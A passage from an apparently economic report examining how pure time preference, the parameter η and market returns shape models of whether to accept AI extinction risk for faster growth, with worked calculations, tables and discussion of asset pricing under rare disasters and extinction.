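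It also matters who chooses the safety policy, because the planner acts for all of humanity and competing companies do not. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to human-level AI. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and in a large enough market firms keep racing even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse their result.

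The most important limit on applying Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model to AI is that it covers danger from technology that already exists, whereas Jones models the danger of introducing it. If building advanced AI carries a 5% chance of killing everyone whenever it happens, building it ten years earlier leaves that chance unchanged, and never building it avoids the danger. For risks from introducing a technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can raise or lower cumulative risk, although a good policy response widens the range of cases in which acceleration lowers it.

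Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the claim more carefully in the latest version. They find that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Faster technological growth increases consumption and reduces risk until it reaches that rate. Beyond it, society faces the kind of trade-off that Jones studies.

### Where ρ still matters

"Any discount rate" refers to the direction of the effect. The size of the risk still depends heavily on ρ, because ρ limits how much the future can be worth. When η is above 1, V cannot exceed 1/(ρ(η − 1)). This limit is 100 with the simulation's numbers and 2,000 with Stern's ρ of 0.1%.

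Lowering ρ from 2% to 0.1% in the same equations, with everything else unchanged, would have the planner giving up about 60% of potential consumption for safety from the start, instead of nothing until about year 100. Today's hazard would be roughly 0.016% a year, and humanity's chance of long-term survival would rise from 65% to about 96%. Faster technology lowers the risk at either value of ρ.

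Trammell and Aschenbrenner, citing the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, note that people worried about the long-term future often argue for a lower ρ. They add that making society richer affects safety policy in a similar way to lowering ρ. Their ρ can include natural extinction risk as well as pure time preference, but they cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than one chance in 870,000 of ending humanity in a given year. Almost all of the 2% in their simulation must therefore be pure time preference.

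### Waiting to find out

Acemoglu and Lensman add the option for society to wait. As Jones summarizes their result, delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be optimal if the costs are irreversible. Society can abandon a technology that does reversible harm, so it loses less by trying it early. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm.

In the running model, suppose AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have an 8% chance of killing everyone. The average risk is 4%, below the baseline cutoff of 4.9%, so a planner who must choose now or never should adopt AI. Expected welfare is 328 years of today's consumption with AI and 325 without it. If five years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is, a planner who waits for the result and adopts only if AI proves safe can expect 331.8 years.

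With ρ at 2%, waiting is better than adopting AI immediately even if the research takes 25 years, but with ρ at 5%, it is worth waiting only about seven years. A planner who discounts heavily gives more weight to the years of fast growth lost to delay and less to the long future that the research would protect. The example favors waiting by assuming that the research will succeed and that nobody else will adopt AI in the meantime.

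Delaying superintelligence looks much worse if only people alive today count, because many of them will die while they wait. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. His models discount over time and apply a form of curvature to years of healthy life, and he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In an introduction to the paper, he recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

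### A borrowed ρ and a market value of life

Three of the four models with parameters in the table combine a ρ of 1% or 2% with a value of life taken from estimates of what people will pay to stay alive. Growiec and Prettner do not take their value of life from such estimates, and they report results for a range of ρ. None of the four papers offers an ethical argument for its ρ or cites a particular estimate of it. Four papers by five economists are a small sample, but they include the ones that the others cite and build on.

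Macroeconomists commonly choose ρ so that their models reproduce observed interest rates or saving, which makes the conventional value indirectly descriptive. An author who adopts it also adopts the choice of which interest rate to match and which η to pair with it, usually without mentioning either. This may do little harm in a model of business cycles, where most of what matters happens within a few years, but in a model of extinction ρ determines how much the whole future is worth.

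The conventional values are also higher than those that specialists in discounting recommend. The four papers' usual values of ρ run from 1% to 3%, and the three papers with a single preferred η use 1.5 or 2. The medians in the survey by Drupp and colleagues are 0.5% for ρ and 1 for η. None of the four papers tests Stern's ρ of 0.1%, though Growiec and Prettner come close with 0.2%.

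## Calibrating to market behaviour

An economist who wants to derive ρ from market evidence, instead of borrowing a conventional value, can do it in four steps:

1. Pick an observed return on saving, r, after inflation.
2. Estimate g, the rate at which people expect consumption per person to grow.
3. Take η from other evidence, such as how people save, work or deal with risk.
4. Put all three into the Ramsey rule and solve for ρ, which gives ρ = r − ηg.

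If the return is 5.5%, the figure Nordhaus used in 2007, growth is 2% and η is 2, then ρ is 5.5% − 2 × 2% = 1.5%. Choosing the return is hard, because shares pay far more than government bonds and recent returns may already reflect what investors expect from AI. For now, this section takes 5.5% and 2% as given.

This procedure infers impatience indirectly. ρ is the part of the return that the other terms leave unexplained, so any error in those terms produces an error in ρ. If people expect growth of 1.6%, the median forecast in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, ρ rises from 1.5% to 2.3%. If growth is left unchanged but η is 2.5 instead of 2, ρ falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

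### Three pairs that fit the same return

The procedure needs the third step because one return does not fix both ρ and η. The table shows the running model's results for three pairs of ρ and η that fit a 5.5% return and 2% growth. The model's growth with AI stays at 10% and its v at 6. Welfare is measured in years of today's average consumption.

| ρ | η | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Gain from AI | Tolerable risk p* |
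|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 187.8 | 253.1 | 65.3 | 25.8% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 438.1 | 458.0 | 19.9 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 6,571.4 | 6,584.8 | 13.4 | 0.2% |

These figures are this report's own calculations from the equations in Jones. For the first pair, the formula for η = 1 gives 0.08/(6 × 0.035 + 0.10) = 25.8%. For the second, living forever at the utility ceiling of 7 is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. The utility lost before reaching the ceiling is 1/0.035 = 28.6 without AI and 1/0.115 = 8.7 with it, so life with AI is worth 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0. AI adds 19.9 of that, or 4.3%. For the third pair, the ceiling is only 6.59, but living at it forever is worth 6,588.2 because ρ is 0.1%. The losses are 16.8 without AI and 3.4 with it, so AI adds 13.4, or 0.2% of the value of life with AI.

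The first and third parameter pairs both fit the market return exactly, but a planner using the first would accept a one-in-four chance of extinction for 10% growth, while a planner using the third would refuse a one-in-400 chance.

Data on how much people save do not help choose between the pairs either, at least while growth is steady. The simple formula used against Stern gives the savings rate as s = (r − ρ)/(ηr). For every pair that satisfies the Ramsey rule, r − ρ equals ηg, so the formula reduces to s = g/r, which is 36% for all three pairs.

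Matching the market return at least rules out some combinations of ρ and η. Growiec and Prettner vary the two independently, and at their growth rate of 1.75% the combinations imply returns from 1.4% to 8.5%. Their preferred pair, ρ = 3% and η = 1.5, implies 5.6%, which is close to Nordhaus's figure, although they don't justify their choice on that basis.

### Why the pairs agree about carbon but not about extinction

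Suppose a policy raises everyone's consumption by 1% in every future year. The benefit grows with the economy at g and is discounted at r, so it is worth 0.01/(r − g) = 0.01/0.035, or about 0.29 years of today's consumption. This value depends only on r and g, so it is the same under all three pairs. The value of a small increase in growth is also nearly the same under each pair. For example, raising growth from 2% to 2.1% is worth about 0.8 years of consumption.

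Climate policy in Nordhaus's model mostly makes changes of this kind, raising or lowering consumption by a few percent. This is why his run with Stern's ρ and a higher η gave almost the same carbon price as his own parameters.

With AI, the parameter pairs no longer agree, for two reasons. First, 10% growth would raise consumption to 148 times today's level after 50 years, compared with 2.7 times under 2% growth. The value of that extra consumption depends heavily on η, and the gain falls from 65.3 years under the first pair to 13.4 years under the third. Second, extinction would mean losing the whole future, and the future with AI is worth 26 times as much under the third pair as under the first. Together, the smaller gain and the larger potential loss cut the tolerable risk by a factor of about 127.

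The Ramsey rule values one more dollar of consumption, but extinction would eliminate all consumption, including food and shelter, along with the lives of the people who would have consumed it. We therefore can't infer the value of preventing extinction from the value of one more dollar, just as we can't infer the value of having any water at all from the price of one bottle.

### Evidence on η from saving

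One way to separate ρ from η is to watch what happens when returns change. Rearranged, the Ramsey rule is

g = (r − ρ)/η

If the return rises by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/η points, because people postpone more of their spending. Economists call 1/η the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). If growth rises by half a point, the EIS is 0.5 and η is 2. A constant ρ does not affect this response, so economists can estimate η this way without knowing ρ.

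*Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (Hall 1988) applied this idea to twentieth-century American data and found no strong evidence that the EIS was above zero. An EIS near zero implies a very large η. Later studies often reported larger elasticities, but *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers had too often discarded negative and insignificant results, which raised the average estimate by about 0.5. The corrected mean from economy-wide data was zero. For people who own financial assets, an earlier version of the paper, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013), gives a corrected mean of 0.3–0.4, which implies an η between 2.5 and 3.3.

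*A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Gruber, 2013) reports a relatively high EIS of 2, which implies an η of only 0.5. Interest rates may move for reasons that also affect saving, so Gruber used differences in individuals' taxes on capital income instead.

Estimates of the EIS may differ partly because they reflect the behaviour of different households. Aggregate consumption data suggest an EIS near zero, while models that match economic growth and fluctuations usually need one near 1. Guvenen, in *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, traces the conflict to differences between households, most of which own no shares. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, likewise found higher elasticities in rich countries and among asset holders.

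These differences strengthen the objection that market returns reflect the preferences of the wealthy more than those of the public. In classical growth theory, capitalists do the saving that the Ramsey rule describes. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that, on this theory, a planner whose parameters come from market returns has the preferences of capitalists.

### Evidence on η from work and risk

*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) estimated η from how much people work when their pay changes. When the wage of a worker with no other income rises by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more, but the worker is also richer, so each dollar is worth η% less to them. The value of working another hour therefore changes by (1 − η)%. If η is well above 1, people should cut their hours sharply when wages rise.

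Wage rises generally don't reduce work by much, which suggests that η is low. From 33 sets of estimates of how wages affect work, Chetty calculated an average η of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. He then allowed for the possibility that people need to consume more when they work, which would make these figures too low. Consumption typically falls by less than 10% when people lose their jobs, which limits the size of this adjustment, and the average η rose only to 0.97. An η above 2 would require wage rises to reduce work more than any of the studies had found.

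Growiec and Prettner cite Chetty in support of an η of 1.5, which is within his range but well above his average. The difference matters because, in their results for a ρ of 3% and AI growth of 30%, the tolerable risk is 0.28% with an η of 1.5 and 45% with an η of 1.

Studies of insurance and financial markets often imply much higher risk aversion than Chetty found. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that measured risk aversion separately from willingness to shift spending over time. They found that selective publication had exaggerated the average about sevenfold. Their corrected figure is about 1 for studies in economics and between 2 and 7 for studies in finance, depending on the correction method.

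The most common estimate was 1, but modellers most commonly used 10 in their calibrated models, often citing an older paper that had called 10 a reasonable upper bound.

Selective reporting of large, significant results inflates estimates of both the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which makes η look too low, and risk aversion, which makes η look too high. Correcting for this leaves the estimates of η further apart. Those from saving behaviour are now about 3, while those from risk aversion, at least in economics, are about 1.

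The next table shows the fourth step for several of these estimates, again with a return of 5.5% and growth of 2%. The last two columns are this reference's own calculations.

| Source of η | η | Implied ρ | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber, taxes and saving | 0.5 | 4.5% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| Chetty, average from labour supply | 0.71 | 4.1% | 55% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 1 | 3.5% | 26% |
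| Elminejad and colleagues, low end for finance | 2 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Havranek, asset holders, EIS of 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Havranek, asset holders, EIS of 0.3 | 3.3 | −1.2% | None |

In the first row, utility with AI grows at 5% a year and the planner discounts it at only 4.5%, so the future with AI is infinitely valuable. The tolerable risk falls towards zero as ρ does, and ρ reaches zero when η is 2.75. At higher values of η, as in the last row, ρ is negative and the discounted sums are infinite.

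A negative ρ would mean that people care more about welfare the later it comes. That is hard to believe. More likely, the return or the growth rate is wrong, or a single η does not describe people's behaviour. Choosing a safer asset with a lower return would only make ρ more negative.

### Evidence on ρ from experiments

The other way to separate the parameters is to measure ρ itself. Researchers do this in experiments by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of laboratory and field experiments, reports an average rate of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. At that rate, $100 in twenty years is worth about 33 cents today.

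A ρ of 33% is inconsistent with a 5.5% return under the Ramsey rule, because η would have to be about −14. With this ρ and an η of 2, the planner in the running model tolerates a risk of only 2.8%, below the 4.9% baseline, because a planner that impatient also cares little about growth that takes decades to build up.

Experiments measure both steady impatience and present bias, the extra weight many people give to whatever they can have immediately. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that people multiply the value of any delayed payment by 0.938, on top of ordinary discounting, and any delayed non-monetary reward by 0.750. Someone with no other impatience would then need $106.60 in a month to give up $100 now, which looks like a discount rate of about 116% when compounded over a year. The same person choosing between $100 now and a payment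 in ten years would appear to discount at only 0.6% a year. Present bias gives a planner no basis for comparing people living in 2100 with people living in 2150, since neither group is immediate.

People in the experiments were also less patient about health than about money, so economists may be using the wrong rate when they apply one measured with money to the loss of life.

Macroeconomic models use much lower rates, typically around 5% a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, take the gap as a sign that individual preferences may not add up in any simple way to those of a whole economy. But the 5% is weak independent evidence, since modellers usually choose it to match interest rates, given their assumed η. A ρ of 5% with an η of 2 and growth of 2% would imply a return of 9%.

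### One parameter with three jobs

In an AI catastrophe model, η describes how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. It also helps determine how much survival is worth compared with getting richer. For example, if today's utility is 6, growth can add at most one unit when η is 2 and at most 0.59 when η is 2.7.

Studies of saving and labour supply have no data on people with 148 times today's consumption. Using their estimates for the third role means assuming that the same η holds far outside the range of the data and across three different questions.

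The evidence casts doubt on using one number, η, for both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption over time. Elminejad and colleagues find an average risk aversion of 1. They warn that this does not justify setting η at 1 in a standard model, because the evidence on saving points to an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about one third, which implies an η of about 3.

Epstein–Zin preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed around 1990, use two parameters instead. Let R stand for aversion to risk, and keep η for dislike of unevenness over time. The calculation has two stages. First, the planner replaces the uncertain future value V with a certain value that would be equally good:

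CE = (average of V^(1−R))^(1/(1−R))

The planner then combines this certainty equivalent with today's consumption, using η and a discount factor. Suppose V is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The certainty equivalent is 1.41 if R is 1, 1.33 if R is 2 and 1.17 if R is 5, whatever the value of η. If R equals η, the planner makes the same choices as under standard utility.

Separating the parameters would let a modeller use 3 for smoothing and 1 for risk, as the evidence suggests, but it would not fix the estimate of ρ. When growth is certain, only the smoothing parameter, η, enters the Ramsey rule, so an η of 3 still gives ρ = 5.5% − 6% = −0.5%.

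Extinction causes a more serious difficulty. If the value of the future after extinction is zero and R is 0.5, a 5% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 9.75% of the future's value for certain, since 0.95² is 0.9025. But if R is 1 or more, the certainty equivalent is zero for any positive risk. The planner would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction whatever the reward, although people regularly accept small risks of death for higher pay. A modeller can avoid this by giving extinction a value above zero, but the tolerable risk then depends on that value, which can't be inferred from interest rates or people's gambles over money.

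## Which market return to use when everyone would be hit

Nordhaus's 5.5% is a return on physical capital, such as factories, offices and machines. An economist could also start from the interest on government debt or the return on shares, and would get a very different ρ.

In early December 2026, ten-year American government bonds that protect the lender against inflation yielded 2.95% a year above inflation (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The long-term average for this yield is 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). From 1900 to 2025, the average annual return after inflation was 6.6% for American shares, 1.6% for long-term government bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, 2026). After inflation, a dollar invested in 1900 grew to $3,296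 in shares and $1.80 in bills.

Physical capital is harder to measure because most of it is never traded. Its return can be checked roughly by averaging the returns to shareholders and lenders, who together finance a company's capital. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, puts the debt of American nonfinancial companies at about half the value of their equity. If two-thirds of the capital earns the 6.6% return on shares and one-third earns the 0.5% return on bills, the average is 4.6%. Companies also pay tax before their shareholders receive anything, so the full return is higher, and 5.5% looks reasonable.

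The table applies the Ramsey rule to each return, with growth at 2%.

| Return after inflation | r | ρ if η = 1 | ρ if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bills, 1900–2025 | 0.5% | −1.5% | −3.5% |
| US government bonds, 1900–2025 | 1.6% | −0.4% | −2.4% |
| Ten-year inflation-protected bonds, December 2026 | 2.95% | 0.95% | −1.05% |
| Physical capital, Nordhaus | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| US shares, 1900–2025 | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

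The choice of asset alone moves ρ by six percentage points, and the choice of period matters too. Monthly figures in the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) show the inflation-protected yield at 2.04% in May 2026, so an economist who relied on it would have raised ρ by 0.9 points between May and December. Americans are unlikely to have become that much more impatient in seven months. Share returns also depend on the period chosen, even over longer periods. Paul Marsh, introducing the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (2025), put the return on the world's shares so far this century at 3.5%, which would make ρ −0.5% with an η of 2.

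In the running model, moving from the return on capital to the return on shares raises the tolerable risk from 4.3% to 5.3% if η is 2, but lowers it from 26% to 21% if η is 1. The move raises ρ, which gives less weight to the distant future. If η is 2, people in that future are close to the utility ceiling with or without AI, so mostly their survival is at stake. If η is 1, there is no ceiling, and AI's gains are largest in the distant future.

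### Why shares pay more than bonds

When a house burns down, insurance pays to rebuild it with premiums from people whose houses are still standing. But in a depression, the people who would have to pay the claims are poorer too. Economists call such a risk systematic. Somebody has to bear it, and investors will hold assets that lose value in a depression only if those assets return more on average. A share whose price moves for reasons unrelated to the economy need not return more, since an investor can spread that risk across many companies.

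Ordinary recessions are too mild to explain why shares return so much more than bills. Barro calculates that, with an η of 4 and consumption that varies by about 2% from year to year, shares should return only 0.16 percentage points more than bills. The actual gap averaged about 7 points in the seven large rich economies he examines. By the same calculation, bills should return 12.7%, but they returned less than 2%.

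### Extinction and partial catastrophe

Economists price assets with an equation that balances the welfare lost by investing a dollar today against the welfare it is expected to add next year:

1 = E[e^(−ρ) × (C₁/C₀)^(−η) × R]

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, R is the amount an invested dollar pays back, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. If consumption is certain to grow at rate g, the equation reduces to the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg.

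Now add a yearly probability h that everyone dies. Those outcomes contribute nothing to the average, since nobody is left to consume the payoff. The surviving outcomes have a combined probability of 1 − h, or roughly e^(−h), so the required return becomes

r = ρ + h + ηg

The same factor multiplies the payoff of every asset. With h at 1%, a bond that would have paid 3% must pay 4%, and a share that would have paid 7% must pay 8%. Survivors receive these higher returns, but an investor who counts extinction as a total loss expects no more than before. Extinction risk therefore adds nothing to the premium of shares over bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make this point in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, noting that extinction sets the return on both stocks and bonds to −100%.

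A partial catastrophe leaves survivors, and they badly need money. Suppose that each year there is a probability p that consumption falls by a fraction b, while the government goes on paying its debts. Barro's formulas, leaving out ordinary fluctuations, are

safe rate = ρ + ηg − p × [(1 − b)^(−η) − 1]

share premium = p × [(1 − b)^(−η) − (1 − b)^(1−η) − b]

With a 1% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption and η = 3, an extra dollar after the disaster is worth 1/0.6³ = 4.63 times as much as before. A safe bond still pays its full dollar then, so investors accept a return 3.63 percentage points lower than they would without the risk. A share pays only 60 cents on the dollar, worth 0.6 × 4.63 = 2.78. The difference is 1.85, so at a 1% chance of disaster, shares must return 1.85 points more than bonds in years without one. Disasters reduce shareholders' returns by an average of 0.40 points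 a year (1% × 40%), which leaves an average premium of about 1.5 points.

This explains much of the disagreement in the table of returns. Suppose the true ρ is 2% and consumption grows at 2% in normal years. Without the disaster risk, every asset would pay 8%. With it, the bond pays 4.4% and shares pay 6.2% in quiet years. An economist who applies the plain Ramsey rule to these returns gets a ρ of −1.6% from the bond and 0.2% from the shares, both too low. Adding the disaster to the equation gives 2% for both assets, so the choice of asset matters this much only because the Ramsey rule leaves out risk.

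AI could bring both kinds of danger, and they move the safe rate in opposite directions. If a 1% extinction hazard were added to the example above, with its 1% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption, the safe rate would still be 2.6 points lower than with neither danger. A low safe rate is therefore poor evidence that investors rule out extinction. A small example of the partial kind came in October 2026, when AI shares and government bond yields fell sharply as investors rushed into bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). By mid-November yields were rising again because investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

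Extinction can't be treated as a partial catastrophe with b set to 100%, because a partial catastrophe, however severe, leaves survivors who value an extra dollar very highly. If b is 90%, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to them, and the safe rate falls by about 1,000 percentage points. As b approaches 100%, the fall becomes infinite. Extinction instead raises the safe rate by h, because no one is left to use the dollar. Weitzman's infinite value for a guaranteed unit of future consumption also depends on a survivor to receive it and a guarantee that still holds.

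Government debt isn't safe in every disaster. In the countries Barro examined, shares lost 15.3% a year during the Great Depression while government bills gained 7.5%. During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0%, mostly because of inflation. Barro allows for a 40% chance that bondholders lose the same fraction as the economy, which would cut the 1.45-point premium in the example to 0.87. If bondholders always suffered that loss, the premium would disappear. An AI catastrophe that destroyed the state's ability to collect taxes would look more like the war than the Depression.

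### How well rare disasters fit the evidence

Barro tested the idea on 35 countries during the twentieth century. He counted 60 collapses in which output per person fell by at least 15% and by as much as 64%, which makes the chance of entering one about 1.7% a year. With an η of 4, these disasters produce a share premium of 3.6 points, or 5.4 after allowing for company debt. With an η of 3, the premium after allowing for debt drops to 2.4 points.

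Fitting the full premium of 7 points takes an η of about 4.3. In *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, Barro and Jin needed a risk aversion of about 6 for their model to match observed returns. These values are much higher than the average of about 1 that Elminejad and colleagues found in economics studies. They would also make an AI model more cautious. With Barro's baseline values (an η of 4 and a ρ of 3%), the tolerable risk in the running model is 1.3%.

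The simple model probably overstates the effect of disasters, because it treats their losses as permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* found that countries later regained about half of the lost consumption, so its estimate of the premium is substantially smaller. The simple model also implies that greater danger can make shares more expensive, since frightened people save more and put some of that saving into shares. When Barro raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1.7% to 2.5%, the ratio of share prices to earnings rises from 19.6 to 37. Equitable Growth's *Flaws in the Rietz-Barro Explanation of the Equity Premium* objects to what this implies about the high share prices of 1929 and 2000, and doubts that fear of total economic collapse drives the premium at all.

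### Matching the rate to the project's own risk

Even with the correct ρ, the right discount rate for a project depends on whether its benefits come when people are rich or poor. A project that helps most when people are poor does more good than one with the same average benefit that helps most when they are rich, so it should have a lower discount rate. Economists measure this with beta, the percentage by which a project's benefit rises when consumption rises by 1%. Gollier (2023), in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, argues that most public and private institutions use nearly the same rate whatever a project's beta, and that this wastes a great deal of capital.

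The next table continues the disaster example, with ρ at 2% and η at 3.

| Beta | Discount rate | Value today of an expected $100 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (falls with consumption) | 5.8% | $5.40 |
| 0 (unrelated to consumption) | 4.4% | $11.20 |
| −1 (rises when consumption falls) | 2.0% | $37.70 |

Using the safe rate for everything also causes problems. *r Minus g* (Barro, 2020) finds that average returns on shares have exceeded the economy's growth rate, while those on safe debt have not. A benefit that grows with the economy forever would have infinite value if discounted at a safe rate below the growth rate. The safe rate is wrong for such a benefit because the benefit shrinks in a depression and has a beta of about 1.

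In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) find that cutting emissions has a beta close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away, rather than the negative beta one might expect from a form of insurance. The main uncertainty about the next century is how fast technology will improve. If it improves quickly, people will be rich and warming will have more to damage, so emission cuts will bring the largest benefits when people need them least. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietz and colleagues show that beta is negative if the main uncertainty is instead about how the climate responds to carbon and how much harm warming does.

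Dietz and colleagues find that the value of cutting emissions rises with beta, because expected benefits grow by more than the extra discounting takes away. A high beta therefore does not make climate policy a bad investment. The same effect appears in the disaster example. A fixed benefit of $100 arriving in 50 years is worth $11.20 today. A benefit that would be $100 at today's incomes and keeps pace with consumption is worth $12.10 today if it arrives at the same time, although its discount rate is higher.

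### The beta of AI safety

For AI, the sign of beta depends on which danger the spending prevents. Suppose the danger is a partial catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that disables power grids and banks for years. Safety work that prevents it or limits the damage does the most good in outcomes where people would otherwise be poor. Its beta is negative, so a planner should discount its benefits at less than the safe rate.

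Preventing extinction gives almost the opposite result. As people get richer, the money value of their survival rises faster than their income. In the running model with ρ = 2% and η = 2, a life-year is now worth 6 years of today's consumption. After 50 years of 2% growth, it would be worth 49. The benefit of preventing extinction has a beta of about 2, which implies a high discount rate.

Survival still matters at that high rate because the rate applies to a much larger sum. Discounting 49 at the Ramsey rule's 6% for 50 years gives 2.4. The model gets the same answer directly by discounting the utility of a year of life at that date, 6.6, at the 2% rate of pure time preference. The market return is the wrong rate if the planner leaves the money value of life at today's level. Discounting today's value of 6 at 6% would give 0.3, which undervalues survival eightfold.

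The cost and the benefit of pausing AI development each need their own discount rate. The cost is the output AI would have added. If AI would mostly make an already prosperous world richer, that output has a high beta, so a pause costs less than a calculation at the safe rate suggests. If AI would mainly rescue an economy that had otherwise stopped growing, the lost output would have come when people needed it most, so a pause costs more.

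### AI shares as a hedge

All of this treats society as one consumer, but AI could make the world richer while making most people poorer. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studies that case in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). He imagines a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share going to ordinary investors, so their consumption falls by 25%. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, so AI stocks pay more when these investors are poorer. The stocks therefore have a negative beta when measured against these investors' consumption, even though their beta against total consumption is positive.

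In Chen's results, if such an advance has a 1% chance each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these advances kill everyone, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0. Chen holds the total chance of an advance fixed, so when more advances cause extinction, there are fewer survivable disruptions to insure against. An economist who estimated ρ from the return on AI shares would mix impatience with the price of this insurance.

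The insurance is incomplete because much of the profit would go to founders, early investors and companies that do not yet exist. Chen thinks most of the valuation gap would disappear if households could buy those stakes too. Chow and colleagues add that a government might nationalize a company with transformative AI. Rapidly rising technology share prices fit Chen's account, but also the simpler explanation that investors expect higher earnings.

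Chen also argues that households unable to insure themselves might rationally block AI even when it would probably benefit them. AI agents wrote the body of the paper from his outline, and he warns in the preface that this result is wrong as stated and holds only if extinction risk is left out. One problem is that the paper's utility function assigns negative utility to every level of consumption and zero to extinction, so extinction counts as an improvement. Jones avoids this by adding the value of being alive.

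### What asset prices leave out

A stronger objection to market evidence is that no traded asset pays differently depending on how bad extinction would be. Nobody would buy a contract that paid a billion dollars if humanity died out, since nobody could collect. Fear of extinction can still affect prices through h, but h enters the pricing equation only as part of the sum ρ + h. A society that expects a 1% yearly risk of extinction and discounts welfare at 1% would pay the same for every bond and share as one that expects no risk and discounts at 2%. Prices also wouldn't change if investors decided that extinction was ten times worse than they had thought, unless they changed their estimate of its probability or started saving differently.

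People demand higher pay for dangerous work, which a defender of the market approach can cite as evidence of what survival is worth. Jones relies on this evidence for v. But that pay reflects a small risk to the workers themselves in a world that would carry on without them, and it includes nothing for the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

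## Removing AI expectations from interest rates

Market returns also reflect what investors expect from AI. If they expect it to bring fast growth, or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and the return on saving has to rise. An economist who leaves those expectations out of the Ramsey rule will mistake their effect for impatience and overestimate ρ. Using that ρ to judge whether AI is worth the risk is circular, because the answer depends partly on what investors believed about AI.

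Suppose that the true ρ is 1.5%, η is 2 and investors expect growth of 2%, so the return is 5.5%. They then come to expect 3% growth because of progress in AI, and the return rises to 7.5%. Investors are as patient as before, so ρ is still 1.5%, but a modeller who still assumes 2% growth, because American growth has averaged that for 150 years, calculates ρ as 7.5% − 2 × 2% = 3.5%.

| | η = 2 | η = 1 |
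|---|---|---|
| True ρ | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Return when investors expect 2% growth | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Return when investors expect 3% growth | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| ρ inferred by a modeller who assumes 2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Tolerable risk with the true ρ | 4.3% | 42% |
| Tolerable risk with the inferred ρ | 5.6% | 32% |

The error in ρ is η times the growth that the modeller missed. A higher ρ raises the level of AI risk that is acceptable in the model when η is 2 and lowers it when η is 1, as with the move from capital returns to share returns.

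With η at 2, a two-point error in ρ moves the tolerable risk by only 1.3 points, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different η. The error matters much more if people are very patient. With a true ρ of 0.1% and an η of 2, the tolerable risk is 0.5%. The same rise in expected growth would lead the modeller to infer a ρ of 2.1% and a tolerable risk of 5%, ten times the correct figure.

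Fear of extinction has a similar effect. If investors see a 1% yearly chance that AI kills everyone, the return rises by one percentage point, whatever η is. In the η = 2 example, this fear alone would raise the inferred ρ to 2.5% and the tolerable risk from adopting AI to 5.2%. A modeller who then added the same hazard separately would count it twice.

### Why AI should raise long-term rates

In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that both hopes and fears about AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be rich soon want to spend some of that wealth now, and those who expect to die soon have no reason to save. Either way, fewer people want to lend. Their benchmark for transformative AI is growth of 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. In their data,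 real rates had never gone above 5%.

Chow and colleagues tested the claim about growth in a paper developed from the post. Earlier studies had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a forecast based on past inflation from ordinary bond yields, which works badly when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, along with a larger set of ordinary bonds, subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from the ordinary bonds' yields. Their forecasts cover 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, with an average of 0.53.

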